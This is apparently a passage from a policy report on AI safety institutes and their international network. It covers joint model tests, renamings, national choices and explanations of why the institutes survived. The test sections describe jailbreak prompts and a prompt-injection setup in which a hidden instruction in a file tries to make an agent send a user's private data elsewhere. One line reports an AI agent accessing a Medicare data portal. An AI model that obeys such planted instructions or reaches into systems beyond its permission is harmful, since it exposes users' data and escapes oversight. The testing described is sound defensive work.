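The network's ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul statement from which the network grew, but that the US government announced Kenya as the last initial member instead of either country.

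In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned four kinds of work: research on risks, common ways of testing models, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. It qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything.

Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as faked images and voices. The pledges listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* add up to that figure only if South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year is counted for one of its four years. Counted that way, the largest pledge was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency. The Trump administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes within months, so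 much of that money may never have reached researchers.

### Three joint tests and a shrinking American part

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports on the network's three joint tests to work out what each member did.

| Test | Leaders | What members tested | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | General knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages, on Meta's Llama 3.1 | Joint leader; ran the test in 14 languages |
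| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cyber) | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber abilities | Comments on the cyber analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cyber) | AI agents, in nine languages; cyber abilities | None |

The pilot taught members that small differences in method could change a result, so the later tests were mainly about how to test. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the language part of the second one, which went roughly like this:

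1. Members translated over 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.
2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two freely available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
3. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. Staff at the institutes checked the judge's verdicts in the languages they knew.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Adan and colleagues report that the automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 19% of the time in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most of these results come from a single run with two models, so they are better evidence about the method than about AI in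 general.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Singapore and Japan released a joint testing report for large language model safety on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris.

In the third and largest test, members gave AI agents about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one type of task, the user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the file to send the user's private data elsewhere. The agent passes if it ignores the hidden instruction and continues with the user's request.

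The agents did badly. One model's best pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, they passed 60–70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of ordinary conversation, though the two tests used different models and questions. Automated judges disagreed with people on about a quarter of the tasks and were usually more lenient, so relying on them alone would have made the agents look safer than they were.

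In the cyber part, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the aim was to learn about testing agents rather than to rank models.

By February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement, the American contribution had shrunk to comments on one analysis. By July it had ended, although American officials attended the network's meeting in Vancouver that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A staff shortage after the upheaval at the institute early that year could explain this as well as a political decision could. At the same meeting, the members published a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on AI-generated content, a subject Lutnick had just dropped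 from the American centre's work.

The network could manage without the Americans because the institutes in Singapore and the United Kingdom were already doing most of the work. Both had leading roles in all three tests and ran models in each. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but Singapore ran them. The reports may understate what the smaller participants did. Still, the network depends so heavily on Singapore and the United Kingdom that it would struggle if either government lost interest.

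### A name without safety or institutes

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The new name omits the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). Britain became the network's coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's name change to "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. It does not explain why "safety" was dropped, and uses the word only when giving the old name. It refers instead to trust, adoption, jobs and growth. In 2024 the members said they wanted to understand AI's risks "in order to minimize harm". The word "measurement" in the new name does not indicate what the members are measuring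 or why.

The network had reasonable grounds for a new name. By then, four of its ten members had no body called a safety institute. Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, France had chosen another name, and the European Union had an office. "Measurement, evaluation and science" describes what they all do and is less likely to offend a Republican administration.

NIST gave a different account of the network in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The US centre, CAISI, had hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST said the centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. It promised to keep advocating for American interests. NIST also said that CAISI had founded the network in November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, and did not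 mention Britain's new role.

### From running tests to writing guidance

The first results under the new name were modest. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. This is surprising for a network founded to study risks, though some tests only compare models' general abilities.

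The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators who run ready-made tests that a computer can mark. It recommends checking that a test is neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart, finding out whether a model saw the answers in training, and comparing the automatic marking with human judgements on a sample, which the joint tests had shown to be important.

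The members' guidance excludes red-teaming, AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether AI makes people better at dangerous tasks. The members said that new evaluators would probably start with automated tests and that the guidance might cover the other methods later. For now, it omits the methods most useful for studying misuse and loss of control. It is also narrower than the July 2025 test, which was entirely about agents. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

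American influence is clearer in this text than in the joint tests of 2025. The members built on a NIST draft about automated testing, although they also used the EU's code of practice and a Singaporean testing kit. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. The renaming may not have caused the pause, but since then the network has published only advice and essays.

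Members can share methods but have no claim on models. So the network gave Britain no remedy in the access dispute of September 2026.

### What five other governments chose

Australia had belonged to the network for a year when its Labor government announced an institute on 25 November 2025 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The institute received A$29.9 million (about US$20 million), according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan*. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said that AI could revitalise industry if people adopted it "properly and safely", and the Australian government (2025) added that the institute would strengthen public confidence. Information Age reported that the institute's job includes checking that AI companies obey Australian law and advising on new legislation, which links it more closely to regulation than most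 institutes. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that the institute would share information and possibly staff with its British counterpart. By November, after an AI agent had accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, the government was proposing a separate AI safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

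France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before it hosted the Paris summit. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a computer science institute, and has no separate legal identity. The government wanted it to study risks to national security, support regulation and test how reliable models are. The word "security" in its name is weak evidence of a turn away from safety, because French often uses *sécurité* for both. INESIA continued after François Bayrou, who was prime minister when it was announced, lost office that September. In the network's 2026 essays, it advised evaluators with little money to start by identifying the decision a test is meant to inform.

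India also announced an institute before the Paris summit, on 30 January 2025, and called it a safety institute. The government chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and other partners do much of the research, and wanted tools suited to India's languages and social conditions. Its guidelines, published that November, favoured existing laws over a general AI law and listed "innovation over restraint" among their principles. The summit India hosted in 2026 also emphasised access. At an event in New Delhi that week, Amitabh Kant, a former senior official, said that AI would not be "fit for purpose" if farmers, women and students could not use it, according to LatestLY's *AI Safety Connect Convenes 250 Global Leaders in New Delhi* (2026). India has not joined the network. The members tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute, and those languages were among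 the ones in which the automated judges were least reliable.

Singapore kept both the name and the subject of its AI Safety Institute. In April 2025 the country hosted a conference where researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere worked on shared priorities for AI safety research. The institute emphasizes products and argues for realistic tests of whole systems as well as models. A company could build a customer service tool on a model that passes every test and still leak customers' data through the way it connects the tool to its records. This emphasis suits a small trading country that builds few leading models but has many companies using them.

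The European Union gave the job to its AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and backed it with law. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, before Trump returned, and the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand access to a model and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, and 27 had signed by February 2026, according to the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli. The Office also does technical work. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025) reports that it was one of three members that ran the cyber tests on agents in 2025. EU policy loosened elsewhere. In the week of the Paris summit, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on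 liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Did the allies follow Washington?

The table sets the main decisions in order, including some from the countries already covered.

| Date | Decision | Compared with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 January 2025 | India announces a safety institute, and France one for evaluation and security | Before any change to the American institute |
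| 14 February 2025 | Britain replaces "safety" with "security" | After Vance's speech, but before the American renaming |
| 3 June 2025 | The United States renames its institute CAISI | |
| July 2025 | The network publishes a research agenda on AI-generated content | Opposite direction |
| 25 November 2025 | Australia announces an AI Safety Institute | Opposite direction |
| December 2025 | The network drops "safety" from its name | Same direction, six months later |
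| December 2025 | Japan plans to double its institute's staff | Opposite direction |
| June 2026 | Canada promises its institute another C$50 million | Opposite direction |

The network's renaming is the best evidence that allies followed Washington. The members agreed to it at a meeting that the US centre hosted, and the new name uses NIST's vocabulary of measurement. But Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore were probably not persuaded that "safety" was the wrong word, because they have all kept it in their own institutes' names. Only Britain and the United States have removed it from the name of an existing institute. Australia chose its institute's name two weeks before the network dropped the word.

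The pattern looks more like a concession to keep the Americans involved. The other members gave up little, because it did not affect their own institutes. No official has publicly described it as a concession. It may have worked, since the United States did not take part in the July test but then helped shape the 2026 guidance.

Most of the national decisions also had domestic reasons. Ministers in Australia, Canada and Japan all wanted the public to trust AI enough to use it, and the EU was carrying out a law it had already passed. Several governments turned to cyber defence in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed them all at once, so they could have made similar choices without copying anyone.

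American policy has also pushed some allies away. After the export restrictions of June 2026 cut Australian researchers off from leading American models, the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* called for home-grown AI, because the decision had been made "in another country's interests". The Academy is not neutral, since it represents scientists who would benefit from extra spending on it, but officials in Britain and Japan have had similar worries.

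## Which explanations of survival fit the cases

The table shows how the institutes score on the four questions about durability. The American and British institutes each have two rows because they fared differently at different times. "Not tested" means an institute has published nothing that would embarrass its own government, so nobody can tell whether it could do so.

| Institute | Political change | Still exists? | Same work? | Comparable money and staff? | Free to publish? |
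|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | New government, from a party suspicious of "AI safety" | Yes | Mostly; lost AI-generated content and effects on society | Money roughly level; lost its director | Probably less than before |
| United States, 2026 | Same president, new security worries | Yes | Testing continues, but other agencies make the main decisions | Money roughly level; lost two more directors | Much less |
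| United Kingdom, 2024 to mid-2026 | New government | Yes | Mostly; lost bias | More money | No sign of a change |
| United Kingdom, since July 2026 | New leader, same party | Yes | Yes, with more advice to other countries | More money; lost access to some models for weeks | Yes, on the evidence so far |
| South Korea | New government after an impeachment | Yes | Yes, with additions | Little change; very few testers | Not tested |
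| Canada | New leader, same party | Yes | Yes, with more on cyber defence | Level, then more money | Not tested |
| Japan | Two new leaders, same party | Yes | Yes, with additions | More staff promised, few visible by March 2026 | Not tested |

Every institute still exists, so the third column doesn't help us choose between explanations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, including the European Union, France and Singapore, and all seven still have one. Anything these bodies have in common would explain that equally well. The other three questions are more useful because their answers differ between institutes. An explanation is weaker if an institute without the supposed protection did well, or if one that had it did badly.

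### A statute

The British institute has several times the money of the South Korean one, far more testers and a record of publishing awkward findings. The South Korean institute appears in an act of parliament and the British one does not, so a statute does not explain the British institute's advantages.

The comparison is limited evidence against statutes in general. Under the South Korean law, a minister "may" run an institute but does not have to, so the case reveals little about laws that would require one. Britain also had a year's head start, a founder in Downing Street and early access to American models. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal basis, but no hostile leadership has taken it over, so it does not test whether a statute protects an institute either.

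Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, argues that writing the US centre into law would help to insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Lewis's findings about American agencies support the claim that it would be harder to abolish. The claim about political influence is doubtful, because the bill before the House leaves publication optional and the director easy to dismiss. Officials could have done most of what they did in 2026 even with the bill in force.

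No government has set out to close any of these institutes, so statutes don't explain why they have survived so far. A statute is still worth having, because it could help protect an institute if a government did try to close it.

### Support from both parties

Party support is the best-fitting explanation of whether an institute survived. Republicans in Congress had backed the American institute before Lutnick took charge of it. In Britain, Labour's own plans required people who could test models, and in South Korea the parties passed their law almost unanimously. In Canada and Japan, the institutes' survival was hardly in question.

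Support in Congress is a poor explanation for everything else that has happened to the US centre. In early June 2026, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Later that month, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to write the centre into law. The centre therefore lost most of its ability to speak publicly when its support in Congress was about as broad as it has ever been.

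The centre also had support inside the administration. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Voters are not an obstacle either, and polling cited in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* found that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

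The institutes may all have survived because nobody with power wanted them gone badly enough to spend effort on it, rather than because they had support. Weak opposition and support are hard to tell apart from outside, but support should bring money or legislative floor time, and in Washington there has been little of either.

### Usefulness to national security

The best comparison among the cases is between the US centre in 2025 and in 2026, because its host, the president and its legal position did not change. In 2025 the centre kept nearly all the tasks that defence and intelligence agencies cared about and lost others that they didn't. At the end of that year, security work seemed to have saved it.

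After Anthropic's Mythos made the subject urgent, the centre lost influence. According to the Journal's sources, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who told it to halt its public assessments while the government implemented Trump's June order. A national security memo published the same week left the centre out of its section on AI threats. Some administration officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

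The centre also played little part in the decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's models. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days beforehand, and its director reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities, but Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision.

If the Journal's sources are right, the reports did not stop mainly because the centre was short of testers. The centre still published an assessment of a Chinese model that summer, but the halt has lasted longer than its stated purpose suggested. The June order gave agencies 60 days to set up the new process, and ABC News was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing.

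Security work protects government AI testing, but it protects the particular body doing the testing only until a more powerful one wants the job. It also reduces an institute's freedom to publish, since a civilian agency can share its findings with outside researchers and an intelligence agency usually won't.

The British institute has so far had the benefit without the rivalry. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer. British security officials seem to treat it as a supplier. It is impossible to say whether this is by design or because of personal relations, and the same is true of the American pair. Cairncross has left, so if the reports resume under his successor, he was probably a large part of the explanation.

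### Demand from the companies tested

Developers want these institutes. The Journal reported that OpenAI talked to administration officials in 2026 about preserving the centre's power. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the centre weeks earlier. Edwards reports that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which should have suited the security agencies. But the White House then had the centre take down its announcement of them.

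The British case also suggests that a company's goodwill is useful but gives way when the company's own government objects. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described how Britain had kept its access after Anthropic withheld a model, he named the American government before the laboratories.

The analysts quoted in the Journal thought developers might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. A centre that can test and advise but not delay a release suits developers much better. Company demand may therefore help an institute survive, but only if the institute stays weak. David Sacks, the investor who advises the White House, objects to overzealous testing whoever does it, so not everyone close to the industry accepts even that arrangement.

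The explanation has almost nothing to say about Canada or South Korea, where American developers had little reason to lobby ministers.

### Size, host and staff

Low cost is a plausible reason for governments to leave an institute alone, since a minister looking for savings gets very little from closing a unit that costs $10 million a year. But the largest institute has done best, so being small is not necessary for survival. This doesn't prove that size protects an institute, because its success may have brought it more money.

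A small institute is also easy to weaken. Dismissing one director or moving three senior officials would barely affect a large agency, but both affected the US centre. It can also be hard for a small institute to grow. Transformer's sources say the attempt to authorise more money for the centre failed because a House rule caps what a bill may authorise, currently at $20 million for the centre. The rule probably explains the failure better than party politics does.

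The same article puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that is spread over two years. This would account for IFP's figure. It also means the centre's budget held up better after 2024 than it appears from appropriations alone, though the loan will run out.

Being part of an established agency helped the US institute in 2025, when it survived the repeal of Biden's order as a unit of NIST. ETRI probably protected the South Korean institute in the same way. But NIST could not prevent the halt on publishing in 2026, and the British institute has not needed an older host agency. A host seems to protect an institute from neglect and accident, but much less from deliberate intervention by higher officials.

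Some members of Congress now question whether NIST is the right host. The House bill calls for a study of moving the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and Transformer reports that the Departments of Energy, War and State have also been discussed. The argument for leaving Commerce is that a department whose mission is economic growth will sometimes find safety work inconvenient. Energy also has supercomputers and staff who work on national security. But leaving NIST would separate the centre from the only institution whose reputation for neutral measurement it can draw on, and the centre would have to compete with much larger programmes.

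The remaining explanation is that an institute's staff are hard to replace. Very few people can test an advanced model, and a government that disbands a team of them can't expect to hire it back. Many of the British institute's technical staff took pay cuts to join, according to Mint, and the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the Commons committee's report says the institute's work depends on access to talent and voluntary cooperation. This gives ministers a reason for caution, but it did not protect Collin Burns, whom Transformer calls highly respected and whom the White House removed after four days. Because testers are scarce, they also get other job offers, so an institute can lose its best people without anyone deciding to close it.

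### Public alarm

Alarm can't be the general explanation, because every first handover in the table came before Mythos in April 2026 and the hacking incidents of that summer. Only Andy Burnham's arrival in Downing Street came after them.

Alarm is a good explanation for what happened next in some countries. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports comments that AI was a peripheral subject for the new prime minister until an attack on the work and pensions ministry and the institute's letter in November. That is probably right about Burnham's personal interest, but it is too simple an account of his government, which had already given the institute another £120 million in October.

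In the United States, the same alarm led to a new process at the National Security Agency, a voluntary accord and a Super Intelligence Force, but it has not led to more money for the centre. Alarmed governments want testing, but not necessarily from the body that already does it.

### Causes that cannot be pulled apart

Several of these explanations were true at once in the cases where they matter most. When the US centre survived in 2025, it cost little, sat inside NIST, did security work and had Republican support in Congress. The other cases don't separate the effects of these four features, so any claim about which one mattered to Lutnick is a guess.

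Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, had the same difficulty comparing six ways of governing AI, including the UK institute. Among these cases, the most capable AI systems were also the ones overseen by the weakest institutions, so Rost could not tell which of the two caused the strain. Rost concludes that six cases are enough to look for patterns but not to establish causes. The same limit applies to comparing five countries over three years.

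The cases are also not independent. Mythos reached all the governments in the same month, and the White House's request to two companies changed what a British institute could test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, lists the renamings in London and Washington and the changing titles of the summits, and says that each shift had its own cause although all moved away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. If that is true, the shifts are several pieces of evidence about how governments behave, but if the governments were responding to one change of mood, they are closer to a single piece. The British renaming came three days after Vance's speech, which makes complete independence hard to believe, but nobody has shown a link.

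We would learn more from a government's failed attempt to close an institute than from several more years of unchallenged survival, because we would see who defended the institute and whether a law or a budget line stopped the closure.

### Has an institute that adapts survived?

The dispute over what counts as survival began with the renaming of the British institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had cut out harms it had earlier promised to tackle through the institute, and that he could not see a plan to deal with them elsewhere. The founding promise supports him, since Rishi Sunak had said that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking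 organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

Kyle, the minister responsible, told the Commons science committee that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body. The institute did keep testing for dangerous abilities, as he had promised. But his claim that the work would not change is true only if social harms were never really part of the job, which is doubtful because the institute had until then covered the wider effects of AI on society.

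Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She was concerned less about the subjects the UK institute had dropped than about how well it would handle the ones it kept. She feared that working with the defence ministry would lead to "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and the approval of military systems that were not ready, and she wanted evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry. The institute's published work since then does not support her fear, because it has reported exploitable weaknesses in every system it tested. But she was worried about its work for the military, which is not public.

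In the American case, the defenders' best evidence is that Paul Christiano, whose appointment had caused a row in 2024, was still the centre's head of AI safety a year after MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the institute's core mission would continue. The administration would probably not have kept him if it had wanted the centre to exist in name only. Two people familiar with the centre also told Transformer at the time that it was still testing and researching much as it had under Biden.

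But Transformer concludes that the centre "has been sidelined", citing the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. In September 2025 OpenAI publicly credited the centre with finding two serious flaws. Either the centre has found less since then, or its findings no longer reach the public. The article's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports many safety groups, so the article has a point of view, though anyone can check the documents.

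Critics tend to conflate dropping a subject with stopping an institute's reports. An elected government is entitled to drop a subject, and everyone can see that choice and argue about it, as Birtwistle did. Stopping the reports is worse, because outsiders then lose their means of noticing what else has changed. Reporting to politicians is not a problem in itself. The British institute wrote to the prime minister about loss of control, and he had the letter published. The American centre may be writing equally alarming things to the White House, but nobody outside would know.

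"Survived in name only" is wrong about Britain. It overstates the US centre's decline as a government adviser, but it is fairly accurate from the viewpoint of a hospital or bank that used to read the centre's reports on models. The centre's defenders reasonably reply that a team that stays together can start publishing again as soon as a minister allows it, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment, which shut in 1995, has never reopened. The strength of this argument depends on how many staff are willing to wait.

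### Evaluators outside government

If politicians can silence a government tester, one answer is to put the testing somewhere else. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, starts from a weakness in the present private market. Developers either test their own models or choose the firm that does it. The proposal would work roughly like this:

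1. A federal clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits audit firms that meet them.
2. Developers who opt in pay fees, which finance the system and help new audit firms get started.
3. The clearinghouse, not the developer, decides which firm audits which model.
4. The government oversees the audit firms directly.

The important step is assigning auditors, which removes much of the temptation for a firm to be lenient with a developer that could drop it next year. The authors also think government agencies will be less able to do neutral technical work themselves. They blame recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

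The clearinghouse would be a federal body with its own leaders to appoint and dismiss, so *Slaughter* is a reason to worry about it too. Because the scheme is opt-in, the developer with the most to hide could stay out. Congress would also have to create the clearinghouse, and in more than two years of trying it has not managed to create a much simpler centre.

Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind a bill to require reviews by the National Security Agency, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He is right about the most dangerous tests, which depend on classified information. His argument is much weaker for ordinary questions, such as how easily a jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards. His bill also allows for limited capacity inside government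 by letting a developer release its model if officials miss their deadline.

Other proposals keep a public body in charge of private testers. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the US centre would leave NIST and certify the auditors of AI developers. The developers could ignore the auditors' advice. The Commons committee wants a new British regulator that could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, while ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. The committee also thinks checking AI systems could become an export industry.

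Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) goes furthest in the other direction. It argues that no new agency is needed because developers agreed, under the White House accord, to embed evaluators in their laboratories. It would also have those evaluators check that companies spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users. Embedded evaluators would see things that visiting testers don't, such as models still in training, but the accord is voluntary. Checking computing power is also accounting work, and would take the evaluators' time from safety.

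All of these arrangements are exposed to politics. The closest American model for the clearinghouse is the non-profit board that has overseen company auditors since 2002, which Congress created after the Enron scandal and which is funded by fees. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. Spreading the tests over many private firms would still make testing harder to stop, because no official could silence all of the firms by dismissing one director. Somebody in government would have to set the standards and read the results, which the existing institutes already know how to do.
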